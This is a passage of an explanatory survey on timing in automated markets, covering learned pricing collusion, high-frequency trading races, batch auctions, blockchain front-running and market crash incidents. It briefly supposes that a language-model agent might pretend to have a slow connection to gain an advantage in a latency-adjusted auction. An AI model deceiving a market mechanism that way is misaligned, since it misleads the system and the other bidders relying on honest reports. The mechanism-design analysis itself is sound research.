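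If both firms update at that moment, both raise their prices and each earns 3. Each firm's estimate of what the high price earns rises to 2.1, so both keep charging it. If only A updates, it earns 0 because B is still undercutting it. A's estimate for the high price falls to 1.8, and A returns to the low price at its next update. B has earned 4 from its low price and has even less reason to raise it. The firms can escape the price war only by raising their prices together, which neither can arrange.

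The simulations with 20 possible prices followed the same pattern, and at $q = 0$ profits were close to the competitive level. In another run, Conjeaud and colleagues switched the programs to separate updates after 100,000 joint ones. Before the switch, the firms had been alternating between high and low prices. Afterward, they failed to coordinate on high prices again and charged low prices most of the time.

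#### Seeing a rival's average or current price

Programs that can see a rival's price can also keep prices high by punishing a price cut and then returning to the high price. This makes undercutting unprofitable, but it works only if the program can detect a cut.

Conjeaud and colleagues gave some programs the rival's average price since their own last update and others its current price. Suppose a rival charges $10 for the first three-quarters of the time since that update and $6 for the last quarter. The average is $9, which makes the $4 cut look like a $1 cut, while the current price shows the full cut. This problem doesn't arise when the firms always update together, because the rival has charged only one price since the last update.

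This would explain why programs that saw current prices colluded at almost any level of synchrony. Conjeaud and colleagues tested for punishment by forcing one program to cut its price and recording how both reacted. Programs that saw current prices consistently responded with cuts of their own and later returned to high prices. When programs saw average prices instead and there was little synchrony, there was hardly any punishment, and the collusion index was barely above that of programs that behaved at random.

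Each of these programs needed a million updates to learn. A firm that changed its price once a minute would take almost two years to make that many, and its market would change in the meantime. It could train the program in a simulation first, but Conjeaud and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which such programs stopped colluding outside the environment they were trained in. For similar reasons, *Algorithmic collusion* concluded in 2021 that it was probably too early to change competition law for self-learning programs. It found more reason for concern in competing firms that hand their pricing to the same central algorithm.

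Language models need no such training, but it may be harder to tell whether they are colluding. In the double auction, average prices among GPT-5.4 mini's traders were 6–17% above the competitive level, but Struski and colleagues do not attribute this to collusion. High prices alone are therefore weak evidence that a group of language models has learned to cooperate against buyers.

### Taking turns to choose a pricing rule

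Updating prices at separate times protected buyers from the programs without memory, but in *Pricing with algorithms* firms also act at separate, random times and end up colluding. Each firm chooses a rule that sets its price in response to its rival's. Software applies the rule almost instantly, and the firm cannot change the rule until its next random opportunity.

A firm that can charge only a high or a low price has four possible rules: always charge the low price, always charge the high price, match its rival, or do the opposite of its rival. Suppose firm A always charges the low price, and firm B gets a chance to choose its rule. B earns the same profit for now whether it always charges the low price or matches A. But if B matches, A has a reason to raise its price when its own turn comes, because B's software will follow immediately.

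With the profits from the last example, A then earns 3 instead of 1. The matching rule is also A's best choice. If A always charged the high price, B could undercut it at the next opportunity and earn 4 until A could respond. When both match, each firm immediately copies the other's price cuts, so neither gains by cutting first.

A permanent price war therefore cannot be an equilibrium in this model. Under two standard descriptions of how profits depend on prices, firms with two prices to choose from always end up both charging the monopoly price. With more prices, the firms have many more rules to choose from (27 for three prices and 256 for four), and the result is less extreme. Both still earn more than the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns about what it would at the monopoly price, or more.

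The two models give different results because firms commit to a price in one and to a pricing rule in the other. When a learner without memory raises its price alone, its rival's price stays the same until the next update, and the attempt fails. When a firm raises its price against a matching rule, the rival's price rises almost at once. The time between rule revisions even helps the firms collude, because one firm can rely on its rival's rule staying in place. In the simulation by Conjeaud and colleagues, the programs that could see current prices are an intermediate case, because they committed to no rule but learned to respond predictably to their rival.

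One remedy that Conjeaud and colleagues suggest, randomising the times at which firms may change prices, would therefore do little against software that matches rivals' prices between those times. A regulator would also have to limit how quickly the software can respond or what data it receives. However, the proof in *Pricing with algorithms* assumes that a firm can easily work out its rival's rule by trying different prices, and that firms respond only to the rules currently in force. If they can also respond to the history of play, many more equilibria exist, including some with lasting conflict.

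### Fuel prices in Western Australia and Germany

Conjeaud and colleagues compare their results with two fuel-price schemes that were both meant to help drivers find cheap petrol. Australia's competition regulator and academic economists have long argued about the effect of one of them, FuelWatch, Western Australia's once-a-day pricing rule. Conjeaud and colleagues cite Wang (2009), Byrne and de Roos (2019) and Adams (2025) as evidence of higher prices and tacit collusion, meaning collusion without explicit agreement.

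If FuelWatch did raise prices, the daily schedule may have made it easier for stations to interpret one another's prices and raise them together, as in the simulation. That effect would have had to outweigh the effect of the longer reaction lag. A station that undercuts its rivals under FuelWatch keeps its advantage for a whole day before they can respond, which should make undercutting more attractive. Slower reactions made cooperation harder for this reason in Friedman and Oprea's experiment.

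They cite a 2026 study by Montag and colleagues for the improvement in competition under Germany's scheme, the Markttransparenzstelle für Kraftstoffe. German stations can see one another's current prices, and in the simulation that was enough to sustain collusion even when sellers didn't update their prices at the same time, so the improvement doesn't clearly support the view that separate updates protect buyers.

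The difference may arise because the simulated customers always know both firms' prices. Publishing prices in the simulation can therefore help only the sellers. In Germany, publication also helped drivers find cheaper stations, which gave each station more to gain from a price cut. The simulation leaves out this benefit, so it cannot predict the overall effect of a transparency scheme.

Pricing software seems to have had the opposite effect in Germany. *Pricing with algorithms* cites a 2021 study by Assad and colleagues, who found that German petrol stations earned higher margins after adopting such software, but only if they had competitors. In markets with just two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. If the software had only cut costs or predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. This suggests that the programs weakened competition by responding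 to each other.

Conjeaud and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what sellers' programs can see without hiding prices from customers. A platform that controls access to its data could give sellers only averages over time. Limiting access is harder with petrol, because a station's software can read the same public prices as a driver, so a regulator would have to restrict automated price collection. Competition law may not help either. *Algorithmic collusion* explains that the main US statute forbids agreements between firms, and courts have not treated it as an agreement when each firm independently considers its rivals' likely reactions. Conjeaud and colleagues say that an explicit agreement to synchronise price updates would be illegal. But two firms whose programs learn to respond to each other's prices may never have agreed on anything.

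## Trading venues: measured speed races and rule changes

Trading programs on financial exchanges compete to act first, often by millionths of a second. Researchers have measured these races and studied what happened when exchanges changed their timing rules.

### How an order book turns news into a race

Most exchanges use a continuous limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. If an incoming order matches the price of a standing offer, the trade happens immediately. Otherwise the new order joins the list. Traders can cancel their offers at any time. The exchange's computer processes messages about a stock one at a time, in order of arrival. If two arrive at the same moment, it still processes one before the other.

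A market maker is a trader that keeps offers to buy and sell on the list and earns the spread, the difference between its two prices. Suppose a share is worth $100, and a market maker offers to buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01. The price of a closely related contract then jumps in Chicago, and every trading firm can see that the share is now worth $100.10. The market maker rushes to cancel its out-of-date, or stale, offer to sell. Other firms rush to buy at the stale price first, which traders call sniping, and a firm that succeeds gains 9 cents a share.

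Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the design of the market causes the problem, since sniping occurs even if no firm is faster or better informed than the others. In their model, $N$ equally fast firms see the news at once. One firm tries to cancel an offer that the news has made stale, while the other $N-1$ try to buy it. Each message is equally likely to arrive first, so a sniper buys at the stale price with probability $(N-1)/N$, which is 50% with two firms and 90% with ten. The firms' moves are simultaneous because none knows what the others have done when it acts, but the order book ranks them as if they were sequential.

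The market maker passes the cost of sniping on to ordinary investors through a wider spread. Suppose there are five fast firms, and nine investors each trade one share between one piece of news and the next. News always moves the share's value by 10 cents, and the market maker's prices are $h$ cents away from that value. The market maker earns $9h$ from investors and loses $10-h$ in the four-fifths of cases in which a sniper beats it. Each sniper gains $10-h$ in one-fifth of cases. Firms are willing to act as market maker only if it pays as well as sniping, so

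$$9h-\tfrac{4}{5}(10-h)=\tfrac{1}{5}(10-h), \quad\text{which gives } h=1.$$

Investors therefore pay 1 cent per trade, and each of the five firms earns 1.8 cents per piece of news. The market maker has no other costs in this example, so without sniping, competition would push $h$ to zero. The number of firms doesn't affect the spread, because the equation simplifies to $9h=10-h$ for any $N$.

If every firm doubled its speed, they would still be tied and investors would pay the same. But a firm that was faster than all the others could take the whole 9 cents, so each has a reason to invest in speed. The restaurants that pay for faster reply software are in the same wasteful contest. According to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021), trading firms buy things like microwave links, undersea cables, specialised hardware, and sites next to exchanges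 or on their roofs. In about a decade, the firms went from competing over milliseconds to competing over microseconds (millionths of a second) or even nanoseconds (billionths).

Kokabisaghi, Dorsman and Pauwels (2019), in *To snipe or not to snipe, that's the question!*, modelled sniping as a repeated game between firms that weigh losses more heavily than gains. In their model, if the firms dislike losses enough, they all do better when each snipes only some of the time, but each is tempted to snipe at every opportunity. A single race cannot show that a firm is sniping too often, because firms that show restraint still snipe sometimes. Kokabisaghi and colleagues therefore propose a statistical test that accumulates evidence over many races.

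### Measuring the races in London

An ordinary order-book record shows who won a race but not who lost, because a failed order never changes the book. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records through the UK's financial regulator. The records covered 43 trading days in 2015, all the companies in the FTSE 350 share index, and about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to traders whose attempts to trade or cancel came too late.

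Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and some succeeded while others failed. The attempts also had to come so close together that none could be a response to another. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest traders needed at least 29 microseconds to react, so the cut-off was usually about 179 microseconds. It varied with the exchange's actual processing time, up to a limit of 500 microseconds.

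Where results differ between the two groups of companies, the table shows those for the FTSE 100, the hundred largest. The winning margins and the share of races won by the top six trading firms cover all 350 companies.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per stock per day | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5–10 microseconds |
| Median winning margin | 46 microseconds |
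| Share of trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Share of races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |

The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner's trade had lost money one second later. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for an average FTSE 100 stock. Competing messages arrived so close together that small random differences in the exchange's computers reversed their order about 4% of the time, and the message that arrived later won.

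Cancellations won only about 10% of races. The average race had 3.3 participants, so cancellations would have won about 30% if one participant had always been a market maker as fast as the others. The actual share was lower because many stale offers belonged to slower firms. Of the offers taken in races, the top six firms took about 80% but had posted only 42%.

Slow firms can still afford to post offers. In the earlier example, a slow market maker loses $10-h$ cents to a sniper every time there is news. At $h=1$, the 9 cents it earns from investors exactly covers this loss. Aquilina and colleagues showed that the same holds in the full model, where fast and slow firms can both be market makers.

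Aquilina and colleagues estimated that racing costs other traders about 0.53 basis points, or 53p on a trade of £10,000. Traders paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points, so ending the races would cut the spread by about 17%. The researchers estimated the total cost of racing at about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. Other definitions of a race gave worldwide totals from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

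The London figures are direct measurements, but the worldwide estimate assumes that other exchanges resemble London's in 2015. The estimate also covers only the money that traders win by sniping, which is a transfer from other traders. The waste is what firms spend on trying to win, which the message records do not show.

### Clearing orders in batches

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, perhaps one every tenth of a second. The exchange collects orders during each interval without showing them to other traders, much as in a sealed commitment. It then finds the price at which supply meets demand and executes all trades at that price. If there are too few shares to fill every order at that price, the exchange divides them in proportion to order size.

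Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, give an example in Taiwan dollars. Buyers want 20 shares at $10.00 and 50 more at $9.99, while sellers offer 50 at $10.00 and 50 more at $10.01. Supply meets demand at $10.00, so 20 shares trade and the rest of the orders remain unfilled.

A batch auction protects a market maker with a stale offer by giving it time to cancel. Snipers' orders may arrive before the cancellation, but they have no effect until the batch closes. Even if the market maker fails to cancel, the snipers have to outbid one another. Two snipers competing for the share offered at $100.01 push the price up towards the share's new value of $100.10, leaving little profit for either.

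Being faster still helps when news breaks just before a batch closes. Mavroudis (2019), in *Libra*, calculated how much it helps when two traders react to the same news and one is slower by $d$. If the batch lasts $L$ and news is equally likely to break at any moment, their orders land in the same batch with probability $(L-d)/L$. Each then has an equal chance of winning. If the orders land in different batches, the faster trader wins. The slower trader's chance is therefore

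$$P=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{d}{L}\right).$$

| Batch length | Chance that a trader 1 ms slower wins |
|---|---|
| 2 ms | 25% |
| 3 ms | 33% |
| 10 ms | 45% |
| 100 ms | 49.5% |

As in the earlier collision example, the slower trader's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of two times, here the winning margin and the batch length. The most common winning margins in London were at most 10 microseconds, and a 1 ms batch would have given a trader who lost by 10 microseconds a 49.5% chance of winning. Longer batches mainly help traders who are much further behind.

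Batches also give computers time to do their work. In a letter to the US derivatives regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that continuous markets are built on the implicit assumption that computers and communications are infinitely fast. Aquilina and colleagues note that if a million messages about one stock arrived at the same moment, a continuous exchange would have to process them one at a time.

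#### Stale prices and last-moment orders

Because no trades take place between auctions, new information cannot affect the trading price until the next auction. The average wait is half the interval, or 50 ms with auctions every 100 ms. In a survey of market design, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) argues that long intervals make prices stale while short ones leave some sniping, so the best length is in between. Aldridge cites a 2017 model by Du and Zhu in which auctions should be as frequent as scheduled news but far more frequent than news that arrives unpredictably. Stale prices are a stronger argument against long intervals than against batching itself.

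Batches can also move the race to the end of the interval. Mavroudis notes that traders may wait until just before the close to use the latest information. A trader who needs 1 ms to act can respond to news that breaks 1.5 ms before the close, but a trader who needs 2 ms can't. With a batch of 100 ms, this difference matters for only 1% of news, but firms may still pay for the extra speed if the stakes are high. Traders may also ask for more shares than they want if the exchange divides shares in proportion to order size.

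### Slowing orders down

Exchanges can also delay orders without collecting them into batches. The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, far longer than the typical winning margin in London. Because the delay is the same for every order, it does not change who wins a race. A message that arrives 7 microseconds before another is still 7 microseconds ahead after both have waited.

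Mavroudis points out that a fixed delay stops snipers only if it applies to them and not to the market makers they target. A market maker can then cancel a stale offer while the sniper's order waits. A uniform delay could give similar protection if the exchange updated standing offers during the wait, using prices it received without the delay. Either way, the delay would have to be long enough for the cancellation or update to take effect, and it would not settle races between two snipers or between two market makers.

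Random delays sometimes let the slower trader win, but less often than a batch of the same length does. Suppose the exchange delays each order by a random time between 0 and 2 ms, and one trader is 1 ms slower. The faster trader wins 87.5% of the time, not 75% as Mavroudis says. The slower trader can win only if its own delay is under 1 ms and the faster trader's is over 1 ms. This happens in a quarter of races, and the slower trader wins half of those. A trader can also cheat by sending many copies of an order, hoping that one gets a short delay.

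Mavroudis's own proposal, Libra, starts a timer when the first order in a race arrives. When the timer runs out, the exchange puts the traders in random order. Cancellations go through without delay. With a 2 ms timer, a trader who is 1 ms behind is always included in the same random ordering as the faster trader, whereas fixed 2 ms batches would separate them half the time. Mavroudis reports that a trial on a live currency exchange reduced sniping and had little effect on the rest of the market.

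Another proposal concerns investors who split a large order between exchanges. *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* (Kuhle, 2022) gives the example of an investor in Albany, New York, who sends orders to New York City and Chicago at the same moment. A fast firm can send information between the two cities in about 4 ms. The orders arrive further apart than that 96% of the time, so the firm can see one execute and buy before the other arrives.

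Kuhle suggests letting investors specify when their orders should take effect and having exchanges keep the orders secret until then. If the Albany investor chose a time 150 ms after sending, nearly all the orders would execute together. This would not help a market maker whose offer public news had made stale.

### Rule changes in Europe and Taiwan

Several European exchanges hold periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. According to Aldridge, a 2019 review by the European markets regulator ESMA found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions used a reference price set elsewhere. About 80% traded at the midpoint between the buying and selling prices in the continuous market. These auctions may protect the traders who use them, but because they depend on the continuous market for prices, they provide little evidence about what would happen if auctions replaced that market.

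Other evidence on batch auctions is mixed. HackerNoon's *The Fatal Flaw in High Frequency Trading No One's Talking About* describes a 2023 study by Zhang and Ibikunle of auctions less than a second apart. Market makers lost less to better-informed or faster traders, but spreads were wider and prices less efficient. The article also cites a 2024 study by Graf and colleagues, who used data from the German electricity market to estimate that switching to batch auctions would make trading cheaper and prices more accurate, but reduce the amount of electricity traded.

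#### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

Taiwan provides a test of the opposite change. Until March 2020, its stock exchange held an auction every five seconds and was the only large exchange to rely mainly on such batch auctions. It then switched to continuous trading but kept auctions at the start and end of the day, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024).

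Indriawan and colleagues studied the 100 largest Taiwanese stocks before and after the switch. Because the switch coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, they compared each stock with a similar one in South Korea, where the early outbreak and response were similar to Taiwan's. Their main comparison also left out February to April 2020. The table shows the estimated effects of the switch.

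| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Price impact: how far prices moved against the market maker within 15 seconds of a trade | +36.4% |
| Realised spread: what the market maker kept after that movement | −10.9% |
| Effective spread: what the investor paid | +5.1% |

The theory of sniping predicts the rise in price impact. The rise was largest in the most heavily traded stocks, where news and related prices change most often. In less heavily traded stocks, the fall in the realised spread offset the rise in price impact, so investors paid about the same as before. Measures of how efficiently prices reflected information gave mixed results.

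The estimated size of the cost increase is less certain than the rise in price impact. In theory, the effective spread is the sum of price impact and the realised spread. The table implies that price impact rose by about 1.7 basis points and the realised spread fell by 1.9, so the effective spread should have fallen by about 0.2, but it rose by 1.1. Indriawan and colleagues estimated each change separately, so the figures need not add up exactly, but a gap this large makes the total effect hard to determine.

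Other studies are more favourable to continuous trading. Citadel Securities, a market maker with a commercial interest in the outcome, reports in *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) that the number of shares on offer more than doubled, spreads fell, and prices became 18% less volatile. Aldridge cites a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, who found clear improvements for small and medium-sized companies but little change in price efficiency for large ones. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more.

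Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure spreads. Auctions do not produce continuous buying and selling prices, so Indriawan and colleagues estimated the earlier spreads from orders left over after each auction. The studies also covered different companies.

None of the studies directly tests the proposal by Budish and colleagues, who suggested an auction every tenth of a second, because Taiwan held one every five seconds. Taiwan's auctions may have prevented sniping but made traders wait too long. Aldridge cites a 2018 study by Twu and Wang, which found that Taiwan's market generally improved when the exchange shortened the interval from 25 seconds to five.

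#### Why exchanges keep continuous trading

Trading volume rose after Taiwan switched to continuous trading, by 15% according to Citadel Securities. Exchanges earn fees on volume, so they have a reason to prefer continuous trading even if it costs investors more. In London, races accounted for more than a fifth of FTSE 100 volume, and an exchange that ended them would risk losing some of its fees. Exchanges also sell fast data feeds and space near their computers, which are worth less to traders if speed matters less.

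These incentives may explain why auctions mostly exist alongside continuous markets. Indriawan and colleagues report that in 2021 the US exchange operator Cboe gained approval for periodic auctions on one of its smaller exchanges and planned to keep the continuous order book there. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets*, name OneChronos as a recent auction-based trading system.

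Taiwan still matches orders of fewer than 1,000 shares in batches. Taiwan News reported a proposal to shorten the interval between batches from five seconds to one, and Focus Taiwan reported in July 2026 that the exchange planned to shorten it.

### Paying for position on a blockchain

Public blockchains show that collecting orders in batches is not enough to end a race. A public blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain without a central operator. It adds transactions in groups called blocks. Unlike orders in a batch auction, the transactions in a block take effect one after another, and a participant called a block builder decides their order.

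In 2020 Daian and colleagues described bots that watch for other people's pending trades and offer higher fees to get ahead of them. The bots need to notice the trades in time, but a faster connection does not guarantee an earlier place in the order, because a rival can outbid the faster bot.

Many blockchain traders use an automated market maker, a program that holds two assets and sets the price by a formula. One common formula keeps the product of the two holdings constant. Suppose the program holds 100 tokens and $10,000, so the product is 1,000,000. If a buyer pays $1,000, the program holds $11,000 and must keep 90.91 tokens, so the buyer receives 9.09.

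Now suppose a bot sees the buyer's order and arranges the block as follows, ignoring fees:

1. The bot spends $1,000 and receives 9.09 tokens, which raises the price.
2. The buyer spends $1,000 and receives only 7.58 tokens, which raises the price again.
3. The bot sells its 9.09 tokens for $1,180.

The bot makes a profit of $180, and the buyer gets 17% fewer tokens. Any bot that sees the order would pay up to $180 for these two positions, so competition between bots transfers most of the profit to whoever receives the fees. The number of competing bots does not change the buyer's loss.

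Maximal extractable value is blockchain researchers' term for the profit available from choosing the order of transactions. Aldridge describes it as an institutionalised form of the front-running that batch auctions were meant to eliminate. Fees transfer money to someone else, whereas spending on cables and microwave links uses up resources. But bots and block builders may still spend resources on finding and arranging trades that profit from transaction order.

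A batch auction would prevent this attack by clearing all orders in a block at a single price. The bot would then buy and sell at the same price and gain nothing. Aldridge describes other approaches that restrict what block builders can do, redesign automated market makers to lose less, or hide orders.

Hiding an order protects the buyer only if nobody can read it before its position is final. If rival bots can't see the order but the builder can, the builder can make the same attack or sell the information to a bot. Even when an order's contents are fully hidden, its timing or the account that sent it may reveal something about it.

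### Language models in these markets

The fastest programs in the London study reacted in 29 microseconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's typical response in the *ROAR* games took 3.2 seconds, about 110,000 times as long. An agent this slow could not win a race on a continuous exchange. If it posted offers itself, faster firms would take its stale offers, as they do with slow market makers. It could instead choose the settings of a fast trading program, and the London results would then apply to that program.

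Language models don't yet seem to have taken over much of this work. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders expected people to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

Such races can occur with any kind of program. If a shop's price is out of date and many shopping agents notice at the same time, the shop is likely to sell at the old price before it can correct it, even if all the agents are slow. In the London data, races were frequent and costly in total even though each was worth very little. The data do not show how often races would occur in ordinary shops, where a seller may be able to cancel an order after accepting it.

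Batching could work for slower agents too, but the batches would have to be much longer. If one agent answers two seconds later than another, the batch must last 20 seconds to give the slower agent a 45% chance of winning a tied race. That is too long for a trader whose prices may become stale within milliseconds.

When delays differ even more widely, an auction could adjust the bids instead of waiting for the slowest bidder. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (Alqithami, 2026) proposes a rule that discounts each bid according to how much time it had to spare before the deadline. In simulations of satellite and internet networks, the rule achieved more than 99% of the best possible total value and removed the measured benefit of a faster connection. But it needs a trusted system to measure each bidder's delay. A language model may be slow because of its connection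 or because it is still reasoning. If the system could not tell which, an agent might gain by pretending to have a slow connection.

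## Incident records: market crashes and network intrusions

Exchange records cover thousands of routine races, each worth very little, but evidence about larger failures comes mostly from reconstructions of individual incidents. Timing played a part in the best-known cases, but other causes may explain much of the damage.

### A $23.7 million book

In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of an out-of-print biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, to $23,698,655.93. Used copies were available from $35.54. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen described how a colleague trying to buy the book found two new copies for more than $1.7 million each. Eisen then followed the prices and worked out the rule each program used to set them.

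Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The table shows the prices these two rules produce, starting from the first price Eisen saw.

| Update | Multiple of rival's price | New price |
|---|---|---|
| profnath (starting price) | – | $1,730,046 |
| bordeebook | 1.270589 | $2,198,177 |
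| profnath | 0.9983 | $2,194,440 |
| bordeebook | 1.270589 | $2,788,232 |
| profnath | 0.9983 | $2,783,492 |
| bordeebook | 1.270589 | $3,536,674 |

The last price is within $2 of the one Eisen recorded. Each full cycle multiplies both prices by

$$0.9983\times1.270589\approx1.2684,$$

so they rise by about 27% per cycle and double roughly every three days. At one cycle a day, bordeebook's price would take about 51 days to climb from $135 to its peak.

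Each rule looks reasonable by itself. A seller that charges 0.17% less than its only rival is undercutting it by the smallest useful amount, such as $9.98 against $10.00. Charging 27% more makes sense for a seller with a much better reputation. Eisen favored the explanation that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin. This is a guess about the seller's motives, but the multiples fit the prices closely.

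A programmer who checked either seller's price against its rival's would have found the intended ratio every time, because the fault lay in how the two pricing rules combined. If one seller multiplies its rival's price by $a$ and the other by $b$, prices grow without limit when $ab>1$ and shrink towards zero when $ab<1$. Because profnath multiplied by 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would eventually have produced an absurd price. A fixed maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb.

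Changing the order of the updates would not have helped. If both sellers had repriced at the same time, each using the other's previous price, prices would still have risen by 27% every two updates. The speed of the updates mattered more, because it determined how long people had to notice the problem. At one cycle a minute, the price rise from $135 would have taken 51 minutes instead of 51 days.

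The loop ended on 19 April, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23. bordeebook followed at $134.97, the same multiple of profnath's price as before, so its program had not changed. If profnath had gone back to its old rule, prices would have started climbing again. This was a mild conflict in which both sellers priced themselves out of a sale that either might have made at an ordinary price.

### The Flash Crash of May 2010

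The Flash Crash was much faster and involved many more programs. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two main US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

According to the regulators, investors were already nervous about European government debt when, at 2:32 pm, a large investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The firm set a program to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same firm had taken more than five hours.

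High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, then began selling them on. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They mostly passed the same contracts to one another, which raised volume without bringing in new buyers.

The selling program treated that volume as a sign that the market could absorb more. Suppose 100,000 contracts trade in a minute and the program sells 9,000 in response. If fast traders then double the volume by reselling contracts among themselves, the program sells 18,000 in the next minute, although nobody wants to hold more contracts than before. As in the book-price loop, each program followed a sensible rule but treated its rival's output as information about the market.

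The E-Mini fell by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 and by a further 1.7% in the next 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, its exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

#### Disputes about the cause

The exchange's operator, CME Group, disputed the emphasis on a single seller, noting that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. These figures weaken the claim that the order was overwhelming, but they don't disprove it, because volume included all the contracts that traders were passing back and forth. It would be better to compare the order with the number of contracts that other traders were willing to buy and keep.

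In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identified each trading account. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their usual trading pattern when prices fell, and concluded that these traders had not caused the crash. The traders' normal behaviour still made it worse, because they took on few contracts and competed with the large seller for buyers.

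In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead others about supply or demand. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but his plea did not establish that his orders caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin argued that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused it and that the large sale, carried out badly in a strained market, was enough to do so.

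Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, stressed a break in the links between markets. Traders normally buy a contract where it is cheap and sell its equivalent elsewhere, which brings in buyers from other venues. When this trading broke down, the seller had fewer buyers in Chicago. These accounts are largely compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Limits on selling programs would address the large order, while better connections between venues would address the missing buyers.

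#### What the pause did

The pause lasted five seconds, which was a long time for the fastest programs and enough for others to update their view of the market. No trades could take place during it, so traders did not have to react to one another's latest sale. The regulators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew. The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped, but with only one crash to study, nobody can rule out that buyers were about to return anyway.

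The pause covered the futures market but not individual shares, where the worst trades came later. Many firms' own systems stopped trading when prices moved too far, and people had to decide whether to restart them. With so few serious offers to buy left, some sell orders matched placeholder bids of a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

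Stopping therefore had opposite effects in the two markets. When an exchange stops everyone at once, no trader loses its place or has to sell to fewer buyers. When firms withdraw independently, those that still have to trade find fewer partners, which gives the remaining firms a reason to withdraw too. US regulators responded with trading pauses for individual shares and later with price bands that apply across exchanges.

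A pause with a known trigger also creates a deadline. If a further 1% fall would halt trading, a trader who fears being unable to sell has a reason to sell now. In a 1994 model, Subrahmanyam showed that this could make a halt more likely. An often cited example is China in January 2016, when a new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on two of the rule's first four days. On the second of those days, it reached the 7% limit only a couple of minutes after trading resumed from the 15-minute halt. Regulators then suspended the rule. Investors were also worried about the economy, so the halts may not have caused all of the rush to sell.

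### Forced selling in October 2025

In some markets, an exchange's program closes a trader's position whether or not the trader wants to sell. This happened on a large scale on 10 October 2025, when cryptocurrency prices fell sharply after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026) studies Hyperliquid, an exchange that, as a last resort, closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes.

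The contracts involved, called perpetual futures, let a trader bet on a price with a position larger than the money they put up. If a trader puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position, they lose the whole $1,000 when the price falls by 10%. The exchange therefore starts closing the position, a step called liquidation, when the price has fallen by 9% and $100 is left to cover the cost of selling.

Liquidation depends on the exchange acting before the price moves much further. If the price drops by 12% between updates, or if there are too few buyers, the sale leaves the account $200 short. Exchanges first cover this loss from an insurance fund. When the fund runs out, they close some profitable positions on the other side of the market, a step called autodeleveraging. Most exchanges use a public formula to rank traders by their profit multiplied by their leverage, and the program closes positions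 from the top of the list.

Hyperliquid used this procedure more than 40 times in about ten minutes. Chitra estimated that it took $45 million to $51.7 million more from profitable traders than it needed to cover the losses. The exchange and its customers had no time to negotiate who should pay, so the outcome depended on a rule chosen beforehand. By the end of November, the total value of open positions on Hyperliquid was nearly 50% lower than before the crash, whereas on some rival exchanges it had recovered. Some commentators blamed the harsh closures, but traders may have left for other reasons.

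#### Unwinding alone or together

The order of moves affects whether traders reduce their positions before the exchange does it for them. In a two-trader model by Chitra, if the traders choose simultaneously, both may keep their positions because neither is sure the other will unwind. If one moves first and the other sees it, both unwind.

Suppose a trader who waits loses 2 whatever the other does. A trader who unwinds loses 1 if the other also unwinds, but 3 if the other waits, because it pays the cost of selling and is still hurt when the other is forced to close its position. As in the Stag Hunt, a trader who cannot see the other's choice gains by unwinding only if the other is likely enough to unwind too. A visible first move removes this uncertainty for the trader who moves second.

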